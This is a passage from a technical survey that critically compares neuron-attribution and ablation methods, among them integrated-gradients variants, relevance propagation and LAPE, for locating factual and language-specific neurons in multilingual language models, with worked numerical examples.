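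Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. The average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. A neuron that merely responds to a gap where a city name belongs could produce part of this difference. Individual examples suggest a more specific response. The two neurons for Dublin as capital of Ireland averaged 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and −0.30 on one that mentioned Dublin and Ireland without that relation.

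### Two scores with the name IG²

Ordinary integrated gradients explains one answer, but a bias is a difference between answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, gave BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is ___" and compared the probabilities of two demographic words, $d_1$ and $d_2$. Their score, integrated gap gradients or IG², follows the gap between them:

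$$\mathrm{IG}^2(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \big|P(d_1 \mid \alpha \bar w) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha \bar w)\big|}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

The paper's text describes this as a gap in logits, but the formula uses probabilities. When only one neuron is varied, its score equals the size of the gap with the neuron intact minus the size of the gap with the neuron set to zero.

Suppose the intact model gives the first word a probability of 0.40 and the second 0.30. Zeroing one of three neurons changes these values as follows:

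| Neuron | P of first word at zero | P of second word at zero | Ordinary score for first word | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

Neuron A raises both words equally. It may only help the model to recognise that a gender word belongs in the blank, and the gap score rightly excludes it. Neuron B creates the gap and gets the highest gap score, despite having the lowest ordinary score. Neuron C determines which group the model favours, because without it the second word would lead by as much as the first does now. The formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so this reversal doesn't affect the score and C wrongly gets zero.

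Liu and colleagues compared their gap score with a simple alternative, which zeroes every neuron that ordinary integrated gradients selects for either word. On their benchmark, a stereotype score of 50 means no preference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In RoBERTa, zeroing the neurons with high gap scores lowered the stereotype score from 62.46 to 57.43 and barely changed the score for telling sensible from nonsensical sentences (91.70 before, 91.39 after). The alternative lowered the stereotype score further, to 53.82, but reduced the second score to 30.61. The model then often preferred nonsense such as "more fish than boys" to a meaningful phrase, so it had not become fairer in any useful sense. The alternative probably also removed more neurons, which would explain some of the damage. Later work has looked for such bias neurons in multilingual models.

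Ai and colleagues cite this work and call their own measure an IG² score too, but their formula has no gap:

$$\mathrm{IG}^2_{\text{adapted}}(w) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\big(t \mid \tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\big)}{\partial \big(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\big)}$$

$T$ is the set of tokens in the correct answer and $m$ is the number of steps. The formula computes ordinary integrated gradients for each token, starting from zero, and averages the results. For a one-token answer such as "France", it reduces to Dai and colleagues' score. If the first word in the table above were the correct answer, the adapted score would rank neuron A first and B last, but the gap score selects only B. A result about one score is therefore not evidence about the other.

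Because scores are averaged over the answer's tokens, a neuron that influences only the first token of a three-token answer gets a third of the score it would get for that token alone. This matters more when comparing facts than when comparing prompts for the same fact, because Ai and colleagues keep the answer in English while changing the language of the subject.

Ai and colleagues compute the adapted score separately for each language version of the prompt. They then compare languages by taking the absolute difference between the scores, and examine whether that difference is associated with inconsistent answers.

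### Where the path starts

Both versions of IG² start from zero, but integrated gradients allows any baseline $b$. For one neuron moved alone, the score is then

$$(\bar w - b)\int_0^1 P'\big(b + \alpha(\bar w - b)\big)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(b)$$

so the baseline determines what the score compares the actual activation with. A zero baseline asks what happens without the neuron's term. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, wanted a baseline that suits different types of model and contains as little information as possible. Their method, AMIG (architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients), replaces one word of the prompt at a time with a meaningless token and uses the activations from these damaged prompts. A neuron with a constant activation of 5 would score close to zero, because damaging the prompt hardly changes it.

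AMIG's definition correctly multiplies the average gradient by the activation's distance from the baseline, but its formula for the numerical approximation multiplies by the full activation. In the earlier example, with an activation of 2 and a baseline of 1, the correct score is 0.462 and the printed formula would double it. This is probably a misprint, since the same team's next method uses the distance in both formulas. AMIG also divides each neuron's score by the sum of the scores in its layer. Positive and negative scores can nearly cancel in that sum, which would make the results very large, and a negative sum would reverse their signs.

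The freedom to choose a baseline also makes it possible to score the language difference itself. Let $w_{en}$ and $w_{ta}$ be a neuron's activations at "of" in the English and Tamil-script versions of the Paris prompt, and let $P_{ta}$ be the probability of "France" in the Tamil-script run. Starting the path at the Tamil activation and ending it at the English one gives

$$(w_{en} - w_{ta})\int_0^1 P_{ta}'\big(w_{ta} + \alpha(w_{en} - w_{ta})\big)\, d\alpha = P_{ta}(w_{en}) - P_{ta}(w_{ta})$$

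The right-hand side is the effect of patching the English activation into the Tamil-script run. The same derivation works in the other direction. A neuron with equal activations in both runs scores zero, however much it contributes to the answer.

Subtracting two zero-baseline scores does not have this property. Suppose the English activation is 2, the English run follows $P_{en}(w) = \sigma(2w-3)$, and the Tamil-script run follows $P_{ta}(w) = \sigma(2w-4)$. The lower constant in $P_{ta}$ represents everything else the change of spelling affects.

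| Tamil activation | Zero-baseline score, English | Zero-baseline score, Tamil | Difference | English activation into Tamil run | Tamil activation into English run (fall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.482 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.101 | 0.582 | 0.381 | 0.462 |

In the first row, the neuron has the same activation in both runs, yet its zero-baseline scores differ by 0.202 because the rest of the model makes that activation contribute less to the probability in one run than in the other. A researcher looking for large differences would select this neuron, even though changing its activation to match the English run would have no effect. The difference in scores still measures how much of the gap between the two probabilities would disappear if the neuron were set to zero in both runs, but it does not identify neurons whose own activation depends on the language.

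Neither AMIG nor the adapted IG² uses the other language's activation as its baseline. Doing so would require matching positions in the two prompts, which the final "of" provides here. If all the activations in a layer change together, the scores would only divide the effect of patching that layer among its neurons.

### Shared neurons across languages

Scoring neurons on translations of a prompt gives one set of high-scoring neurons per language, and the simplest way to find shared neurons is to take those that appear in every set. AMIG does this for English and Chinese. Because scores tend to be larger in some languages than in others, it sets each language's threshold as a fraction of the highest score in that language. Chen and colleagues call the neurons in both sets "language-independent knowledge neurons". In the multilingual models mBERT and mGPT, most of these neurons were in the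 last one or two layers.

To test them, the team suppressed or enhanced the neurons and divided the average change in probability for the target fact by the change for an unrelated fact. They added the ratios for the two operations, so if the unrelated fact changed as much as the target, the total would be about 2. The table shows the totals for three choices of neurons:

| Neurons changed | mBERT, English | mBERT, Chinese | mGPT, English | mGPT, Chinese |
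|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 7.18 | 2.54 | 8.87 |
| The other language's | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| Both languages' in turn | 3.80 | 4.09 | 4.29 | 3.65 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that shared neurons can be used to edit a fact in both languages at once. In Chinese, the shared neurons have a much more specific effect than either alternative. In English, their specificity barely exceeds a total of 2, and changing both languages' neurons in turn works better. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion in only one direction, and a ratio can also be high because the unrelated fact hardly changed.

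Intersections also shrink as languages are added. If a neuron had an independent 90% chance of passing the threshold in each language, it would be in the intersection 81% of the time with two languages, 48% with seven, and 28% with twelve. *MEMLA* (2024) uses AMIG's scores in an editing method for twelve languages. The method treats neurons that appear in all twelve sets as language-independent, and the rest of each language's set as specific to that language. A neuron that passes in eleven languages and narrowly fails in Thai therefore counts as specific to each of those eleven.

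An ablation in *MEMLA* casts doubt on these labels. After edits made in Chinese, the full method succeeded in an average of 65.5% of tests in other languages. Using only the language-independent neurons gave 60.9%, and using only the language-specific ones gave 61.2%. If the language-specific neurons held knowledge for a single language, edits to them should have transferred less well.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, avoid intersections altogether. Their method, MATRICE, scores each neuron on several wordings of a fact in seven languages, including Finnish, Hungarian and Korean. For one language, it takes the mean score over the wordings and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, so a neuron ranks highly only if its score is both high and stable. It then does the same across languages:

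$$S = \beta_1\, \mathrm{mean}(\bar s_1, \dots, \bar s_L) - \beta_2\, \mathrm{sd}(\bar s_1, \dots, \bar s_L)$$

where $\bar s_j$ is the neuron's rescaled score in language $j$. A weak result in one language now lowers the neuron's rank without excluding it.

The rescaling formula, as printed, is a problem because it sets each neuron's lowest score across languages to 0 and its highest to 1, however close together they are. With three languages, a neuron with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and another with scores of 0.01, 0.26 and 0.51 are both rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1. They receive the same final score, although the first is almost equally important in every language and the second is not. The paper's summary of the procedure describes normalising scores for each language, so the code may instead compare neurons within a language, which would make more sense.

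In Cao and colleagues' tests, MATRICE was better than AMIG's intersection at selecting neurons for erasing facts from Llama 3. Setting the selected neurons' value vectors to zero had an average success rate of 68% across the seven languages, against 50% for AMIG and 41% for random neurons. But the edited model kept its original answer on only about 10% of unrelated prompts, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the relatively large number of neurons that must be changed to erase a fact reliably in many languages. Because the edits changed most unrelated answers, and random neurons worked more than half as often as the selected ones, the experiment is weak evidence that the selected neurons store those particular facts.

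### Different wordings, different neurons

All these methods assume that the prompts for a fact have important neurons in common. Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge Localization* (2024), using English paraphrases in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each fact, they selected neurons separately for every wording, then divided the number selected for more than one wording by the number selected for at least one.

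They split the facts into consistent and inconsistent ones at a fixed threshold. With Dai and colleagues' score, 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in Llama 2 and 84% in Llama 3. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the underlying values are low throughout. In Llama 3, only 3% of the neurons for an inconsistent fact recurred on average, and even for a "consistent" fact the figure was just 16%. Weighted by the size of the two groups, that comes to about 5%. (The paper also reports a highly significant difference between the groups, but splitting facts by a value guarantees that the groups will differ in it.)

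Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they edited Llama 3. Erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but more than doubled perplexity on ordinary text. They conclude that, for such facts, the neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact. They add that attention helps select these neurons, since weakening the strongest attention connections lowered the activations of a query's own neurons much more than those of other neurons.

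Unstable scoring could also produce some of this disagreement. Two other methods gave similar proportions of inconsistent facts, but both are variants of integrated gradients, one of them AMIG, so they may share its errors. The editing results are harder to explain by unstable scoring, because they show that the selected neurons matter more for the wording used to select them. Dai and colleagues' filter had hidden the disagreement by discarding neurons that did not recur across wordings.

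Translating a prompt also changes its wording. If two English versions of a prompt select mostly different neurons, a low overlap between English and Tamil does not show that the model keeps separate knowledge for each language. The overlap between the English versions is the right baseline. MATRICE partly addresses this by using several wordings per fact, and its ablation suggests that wording matters a good deal. With only one wording per fact, the neurons it selected in mGPT had 84% of their usual effect, compared with 91.5% when an intersection replaced the scoring across languages.

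Ai and colleagues' mixed-language prompts reduce the problem because only the subject changes, but the new spelling still changes the tokens as well as the language. Names with two English forms could separate these effects. If replacing "Beijing" with "Peking" shifts the neuron scores as much as replacing it with its Tamil spelling, the change in tokens could explain the shift without any effect of language.

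## Scores from output projections, relevance propagation and single-neuron removal

Integrated gradients requires a series of gradient calculations for every prompt, and its scores depend on the baseline. Studies of multilingual models also use three kinds of score that take less computation. The first is the immediate change in the answer's probability when the neuron's output is added. The second is the neuron's share of the output score when that score is passed back through the layers. The third is how far a layer's output moves when the neuron is switched off.

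### The rise in log-probability

Suppose the model skipped all the later layers and converted the residual stream straight into probabilities. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, score a neuron by how much its output would then raise the log-probability of the answer $w$:

$$S_i = \log p(w \mid r + a_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid r)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output. One forward pass produces every activation and the method needs no gradients, but each neuron requires a separate calculation over the whole vocabulary.

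In the earlier two-neuron example, "France" starts with a probability of 0.73. Neuron 1 alone would raise it to 0.90 and neuron 2 alone would lower it to 0.60, so their scores are 0.21 and −0.20. These nearly cancel, summing to 0.01, but the layer as a whole raises the log-probability by 0.13, so the scores add up only roughly. The cancellation is much larger in a real model. In Llama-7B, for questions whose answer is the name of a language, the positive feed-forward scores sum to 77.4, while all the scores together sum to 2.5. The scores of the top 100 neurons sum to 6.4, which is more than the total, so a neuron's score is not its share of the prediction.

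The logarithm matters because the same change in odds affects small and large probabilities very differently. A neuron that multiplies the odds of "France" by 2.72 raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.0027, and one of 0.30 to 0.54. The second rise is about 140 times larger in plain probability, but smaller in log-probability (0.58 against 1.00). The answer's probability usually stays tiny until the late layers, so a score based on plain probability favours the deepest layers. Yu and Ananiadou moved the residual stream in 60 equal steps from its first value to its last, and found that the log-probability rose steadily over the first 40 steps, while most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. In the 32 layers of Llama-7B, scoring by plain probability selected neurons only from layer 23 upwards, and scoring by log-probability selected them from layer 17. Log-probability has the opposite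 bias and may undervalue the last layers, because its curve flattens near the end.

To compare the scores, they used each one to select ten neurons per question, then set those neurons to zero. The 3,141 questions for Llama-7B had answers such as countries, colours and months, and the correct answer was always among the model's ten most likely tokens.

| Score used to select the ten neurons | Mean probability of the answer afterwards |
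|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 21.5% |
| Rise in log-probability | 9.2% |
| Rise in probability | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 10.8% |
| Size of activation ÷ answer's rank in the value vector | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank in the value vector | 18.1% |
| Length of the value vector | 21.3% |
| Size of activation × length of the value vector | 22.6% |
| Size of activation | 22.9% |

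The last two scores select neurons whose removal slightly helps the answer, probably because many strong neurons promote competing answers. The comparison does not include integrated gradients or any other gradient method.

A more basic limitation is that the score ignores a neuron's effects on later layers. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that act directly on the output "value neurons" and those that help to activate them "query neurons". These terms are unrelated to the queries and values of attention. They score a query neuron by the dot product of its output with a later neuron's key vector, $a_j\,(v_j \cdot k_i)$. By this measure, attention in the middle and deep layers contributes most to activating the deep feed-forward value neurons, and that attention in turn depends on feed-forward neurons in the early and middle layers.

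Zeroing the top 1,000 early query neurons for each question lowered the answer's probability by about 95%, against about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. Some of these query neurons may be needed for any text, and few of them favour words related to the answer. Even so, if the model fails on the Paris prompt because it does not recognise பாரிஸ், the neurons responsible are probably query neurons. The log-probability score would instead pick out deep value neurons for "France", which are weak on the Tamil-script prompt only because the model failed to recognise the name earlier.

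### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation does trace these indirect effects. It starts from an output score, such as the logit of "France", and divides it among the components that produced it. It then divides each share among the components before those, and so on towards the input, keeping the total the same at every step. Le and Li's CRANE uses relevance propagation to select neurons for a language. Arora and colleagues apply a version called RelP to individual neurons.

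Dividing a sum is easy, because each term receives its own contribution. RelP makes most of the model behave like a sum by fixing some quantities at the values they have on the prompt: the attention weights, the divisor in the rescaling step, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-g})$ in SiLU. A gated neuron is then still a product of two projections. Removing either would remove the whole product, so both could claim all of the credit, and the "half rule" gives each of them half. The score of a neuron is its activation times the gradient of the output score $m$ in this simplified model:

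$$R_i = a_i\, \frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a_i}$$

One backward pass gives the scores of all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used ten passes for integrated gradients.

Suppose the last layer has two gated neurons and no rescaling step. If the residual stream is (2, 1) and the output vector of "France" is (1, 0), the residual stream directly contributes 2 to the logit for "France".

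| | Gate vector | Second input vector | Activation | Effect per unit on the logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.76 × 3 = 5.28 | 0.5 | 2.64 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 | −0.5 | −0.73 |

The logit is 2 + 2.64 − 0.73 = 3.91. No layer follows, so 2.64 and −0.73 are also the two neurons' relevance scores. The next step passes these scores back to the two numbers in the residual stream. For example, half of neuron 1's 2.64 goes through its gate, which depends only on the first number. The other half goes through the second projection, where the first number supplied two thirds of the input and the second number one third.

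| Route | To the first number | To the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.00 | 0 |
| Neuron 1, gate | 1.32 | 0 |
| Neuron 1, second projection | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Neuron 2, gate | 0 | −0.37 |
| Neuron 2, second projection | −0.37 | 0 |
| Total | 3.84 | 0.07 |

The totals again add up to 3.91, apart from rounding. Without the half rule, each neuron would pass back twice its own score and the total would be 5.82.

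Suppose that an earlier neuron had added (1, 0) to this residual stream. It supplied half of the first number, so it receives half of that number's relevance, 1.92. Its direct effect on the logit is only 1, and the remaining 0.92 comes from its influence on the two later neurons. But removing it would leave a residual stream of (1, 1) and lower the logit by 2.55, to 1.37. Relevance propagation includes an indirect effect that the output projection misses, but its estimate of the size is wrong, because the gates' factors would also have changed and splitting a product's relevance equally between its factors is only a convention. Conservation guarantees that the scores add up, but not that each score equals the effect of removing that neuron.

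### The change in a layer's output vector

Neither the answer nor the later layers enter the score that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024. They measure how far the output of a layer, $h$, moves when a neuron is switched off. For a feed-forward neuron, only the term $a_i v_i$ disappears, so the score reduces to a simple product:

$$\lVert h_{\text{without } i} - h \rVert = |a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$$

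The method is called "parallel language-specific neuron detection" because it computes this score for a whole layer at once. It uses an approximation for the query and key matrices of attention, and it needs no gradients, labels or translations. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score passes a threshold on every document in a sample of that language. The definition does not require the score to be low in other languages.

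A neuron can change the output vector a lot without changing the answer. If the output vectors of "France" and "Italy" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a neuron that adds (3, 3) in the last layer moves the output by 4.24 without changing either probability. A neuron that adds (0.5, −0.5) moves it by only 0.71 but multiplies the odds of "France" by 2.72. In the comparison by Yu and Ananiadou, this same product of activation and length was one of two scores for which removing the selected neurons did not harm the answer. That comparison tested single facts, though, and a neuron with a large output on every French document may still matter for writing French.

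The first removal results came from Zhao and colleagues, who tested Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models from 2023, on summarisation in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They counted each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. Removing about 0.13% of the neurons cut Vicuna's average score from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21, while removing the same number of random neurons made no difference. The selected neurons were clearly necessary, but the published comparison omits English, so it doesn't show whether a neuron selected for French, for example, is specific to French or necessary in every language.

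Other experiments did include English. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the models convert a question into English in the early layers, solve it there, and return to the original language near the end. They removed the selected neurons from one part of the model at a time:

- In the early layers, removal lowered reading comprehension by 7 to 8 points in the other languages and by about one point or less in English. However, they had tuned the boundaries between the parts on the Chinese version of the same test.
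- In the middle feed-forward layers, it lowered scores on knowledge questions by 2.0 points in Vicuna and 2.4 in Mistral, and hardly changed English.
- In the last layers, it lowered summarisation by 1.1 and 1.5 points.

These effects are far smaller than the collapse in the first experiment. The test in the last layers spared the neurons that English also uses, so much of the original damage may have come from those shared neurons. However, that test also left the rest of the model intact, which may explain some of the difference.

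Training the selected neurons raises the same doubt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them in Mistral on 400 documents in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili. Average scores rose by about 2 points in the language of the documents and by 3.5 points in English, which was not in the training text. They present the English gain as a benefit of dividing neurons among languages, but a simpler explanation is that many of these neurons were not specific to one language.

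### Four groups of neurons

*Sharing Matters* compares languages directly by taking one test example in ten languages and grouping neurons by the languages in which their activation at the last token is positive. All-shared neurons are active in every language, partly shared ones in several, specific ones in exactly one, and non-activated ones in none. The groups are assigned separately for each example, and almost no neuron in BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, stayed in the same group across a whole test set of questions about capital cities. Fewer than 10% of the non-activated neurons were inactive on every question. Related languages did not share noticeably more neurons than unrelated ones. In the upper layers, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French.

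Two scores measure what each group adds. The "contribution score" is again the product $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$, divided by the layer's total. All-shared neurons have the highest average, but other groups can add more in total because they are larger. The non-activated neurons do so in a test of logical inference, and the partly shared neurons do so on capital cities. The "effective score" is how much a neuron adds to the logit of the correct answer. In English, it ranged from −0.94 to 1.85 for all-shared neurons and from −0.02 to 0.02 for specific neurons.

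Both scores favour the all-shared group for reasons largely unrelated to the answer. BLOOMZ's activation function, GELU, never falls below about −0.17, so a non-activated neuron cannot contribute much. The effective score also does not account for competing tokens, so it can be positive for an answer that the neuron makes less likely, as with neuron 1 and "Italy" in the earlier example.

Removing neurons is a better test. In the table, "inference" means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and "editing" means answering a question in the language shown, using a made-up fact stated in English. All entries except the percentages in the first column are accuracies.

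| Neurons set to zero (% of all, inference / editing) | Inference, English | Inference, German | Editing, English | Editing, German | Editing, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 41.8 | 96.2 | 55.1 | 30.6 |
| All-shared (9.9 / 8.7) | 16.7 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Partly shared (10.3 / 13.2) | 52.9 | 40.4 | 90.2 | 51.7 | 25.4 |
| Specific (3.1 / 4.9) | 53.7 | 41.7 | 96.1 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
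| Non-activated (76.7 / 73.2) | 36.6 | 31.6 | 36.1 | 15.8 | 1.9 |
| Random (5 / 5) | 53.2 | 42.2 | 96.1 | 46.9 | 0.8 |
| Random (75 / 75) | 36.0 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

The inference task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. An accuracy of 3.5% means the model had mostly stopped giving a valid answer, which is a more general failure than losing the ability to infer.

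The smaller random controls are also too weak a comparison. At most 23% of the neurons are active in any one language on the inference task, so removing the all-shared group silences at least 42% of the active neurons, whereas removing a random 5% silences about 5% of them. Removing a random 75% is a stricter control. Removing the all-shared neurons still does more damage than that on inference, and about as much on editing in English and German, so they probably do matter. On editing, however, removing a random 5% almost eliminates the correct answers in Russian, and removing 15% or 25% does little more. The effect of removal should grow with the number of neurons removed, so those control runs may have differed in some other way.

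Removing the specific neurons has almost no effect except in Chinese, where accuracy falls from 51.1 to 49.3 on inference and from 33.4 to 28.5 on editing. This counts against the idea that a language depends on neurons active in that language alone, at least on these two tasks. The table has no removal results for capital cities, the task closest to the Paris prompt. Neurons in the all-shared group could still differ in how strongly they activate in each language. A neuron with an activation of 5 on the English prompt and 0.5 on the Tamil-script one would count as shared, even though the drop might be why the model fails to produce the answer.

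### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues ask how many neurons a behaviour needs when the rest of the prompt is held fixed. For subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, they compared prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent" and measured the gap $m$ between the logits of "are" and "is". They scored each neuron with RelP on 300 such pairs, replacing $a_i$ with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and kept the highest-scoring neurons as the "circuit".

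To test a circuit $C$ on 40 new pairs, they set every other neuron to its average activation and computed its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap with all the neurons at their averages. If the full model has a gap of 4, the fully averaged model 0 and the circuit 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same fraction after averaging the circuit itself and keeping the rest. It should be close to zero, since a higher value means that neurons outside the circuit can also do the job. The two measures thus test sufficiency and necessity separately.

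About 200 neurons chosen with RelP came close to perfect on both, while integrated gradients needed more neurons to do the same. This advantage may not be general, since on a benchmark of larger components RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as that of a simpler method that also uses a single gradient. The 200 neurons also don't fully explain agreement, because the test considered only feed-forward neurons and attention appears to have run as usual.

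Changing a single neuron's activation can still change a model's answer. In most of 50 questions asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city, scaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The circuit for one of these questions, about Dallas, contained 257 neurons, including one in layer 3 that responds to "capital" in English and one in layer 4 that responds to the word in several languages.

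The English agreement circuit also contains neurons that respond to both English and Russian. One, in layer 17, activates on plural nouns in both languages. Another, in layer 30, has positive activations on the English "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so counting only positive activations would make it look purely English.

Arora and colleagues also prompted the model for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. For each neuron, they tested how well its RelP score separated the prompts in one language from the rest, and did the same for each word and each type of quality, such as temperature. Hundreds of neurons separated the languages almost perfectly. These were spread throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. Tens of neurons in the early and middle layers separated the words or the qualities. One last-layer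 neuron accounted for 24% of the output score on the Hindi prompts and practically none on the others. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controlled the output language.

The output score here was the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron gets credit for raising any of the five, so even a 24% share is weak evidence that it favours the right answer over the wrong ones. The six prompts in each language also differ only in the word whose opposite is requested. A neuron that responds to the Hindi word for "opposite" and a neuron that the model uses for all Hindi text would both separate Hindi perfectly from the other eight languages. Telling them apart would require prompts with other wordings.

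## Scoring neurons by how their activation differs between languages

Activation statistics require the least data and computation of the methods for finding candidate language-specific neurons. They need only ordinary text in each language and a record of how each neuron responds to it, without target answers, gradients or translations. They do not measure what a neuron contributes to an output, so researchers usually select neurons with an activation statistic and then test them by ablation.

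### LAPE step by step

Many later papers either use language activation probability entropy (LAPE) or try to improve on it. Tang and colleagues ran their models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For each neuron and each language $k$, they computed $p_k$, the share of tokens with a positive gate value. They then divided these rates by their sum and took the entropy of the result:

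$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

The entropy is close to zero when one language accounts for nearly all of the sum, and reaches its maximum when all the rates are equal. Four made-up neurons and three languages show how the score behaves:

| Neuron | English rate | French rate | Japanese rate | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.277 |
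| B | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.277 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.765 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.099 |

Neurons A and B get the same score because dividing by the sum discards the overall rate. But B is active on only 6% of Japanese tokens, and may respond to a rare character or to a topic that happened to be common in the Japanese sample. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron to have at least one rate above the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model. In LLaMA-2 (70B) this threshold was 0.515, so only A would pass.

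The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and assigns each one to every language for which its activation rate exceeds the threshold. A neuron like C, if selected, would count for both French and Japanese. In the 70B model, about 23,000 neurons had some 34,500 assignments, an average of 1.5 languages each. The method selects 1% of neurons however specialised they are, so the number selected is not evidence of how many language-specific neurons exist.

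Neuron D gets the highest possible score for three languages, even if its positive activations average 5 on Japanese and 0.5 on English. Tang and colleagues also tried using the mean activation instead of the rate, but ablating the neurons selected this way hurt the model's performance in other languages too. In a gated layer, the mean can also be negative, so it can't always be treated as a share of a total.

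LAPE describes a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text, which may differ from its behaviour on a particular prompt. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of Tamil tokens may well be inactive at the English word "of" that ends the Paris prompt.

### Average precision

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) average a neuron's activation over all the tokens of each text. They rank 3,000 texts in six languages by this average and score the neuron by how well the ranking separates one language from the other five. This score does not depend on a threshold at zero.

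The measure is average precision. For each target-language text, one takes the share of target-language texts among all texts ranked at least that high, and then averages these shares. Suppose two of six texts are in French, the target language. If the French texts rank first and second, the score is 1. If they rank first and third, it is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If they rank last, it is (1/5 + 2/6)/2 = 0.27.

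Kojima and colleagues keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. A neuron that is always less active on French texts than on other texts identifies French as reliably as one that is always more active, but LAPE would not assign it to French.

Kojima and colleagues found that the neurons for any two languages overlapped by less than 5%, and take this as evidence that language-specific neurons are unique to their language. The score makes a low overlap likely, since a neuron that activates more on French texts than on all others cannot do the same for Chinese texts. But a neuron can score among the highest for one language and the lowest for another, which may be why French and Chinese shared the most neurons (93 out of 2,000) in the smallest XGLM model they tested, while Chinese and Japanese shared only 27. Two random lists of this length would share about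 18. Using LAPE on a different model, Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped.

The two studies also differ in what they count as a neuron. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in LLaMA-2 (7B), while Tang and colleagues count 352,000. The larger number matches the total number of outputs from all seven weight matrices in each layer, including the four in attention. Only about a quarter of these outputs are gate values, which LAPE uses.

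### A revised entropy score

LAPE uses the highest rate only as a filter. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, build it into the score:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{LAPE} - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used the same procedure to obtain $\lambda = 0.341$ for Llama-3.1-8B. With this value, neuron A scores 0.07 and neuron B scores 0.26. The method selects the neurons with the lowest scores, so A now ranks ahead of B.

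They then count the languages in which each neuron's rate exceeds a threshold. A neuron that exceeds it in only one language is "language-specific", one that does so in several but not all is "language-related", and one that does so in every language is "general". In their tests, ablating both the specific and related neurons for a language damaged the model's performance in that language more than ablating the specific ones alone. Some of the extra damage is expected because more neurons were removed.

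Zhang and colleagues used these groups to study alignment training, which aims to bring a model's performance in other languages closer to its English performance. Their models solve maths problems in ten languages. For each problem, the model writes several solutions in a language such as Thai, and a translation model estimates how likely each is as a translation of the model's English solution. Training then teaches the model to prefer the more likely ones.

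Zhang and colleagues report that after this training, the model relied more on neurons shared between languages, and each type of neuron activated more in the layers associated with it. This fits the idea that the other languages gain access to abilities the model already has in English. But a neuron moves from "specific" to "related" as soon as its activation rate in a second language crosses the threshold, so small changes in activation can produce some of the shift. The rates also do not show whether the newly shared neurons improved the answers.

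### Comparing whole distributions

A rate of positive activation reduces each language to one number. The distribution-aware method, published in September 2026, compares how often a neuron takes each value, including negative ones. Its authors recorded gate values on 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages and built a histogram for each neuron and language. For two languages $k$ and $k'$ with distributions $p^k$ and $p^{k'}$, the overlap is

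$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

This is the area under both curves, which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

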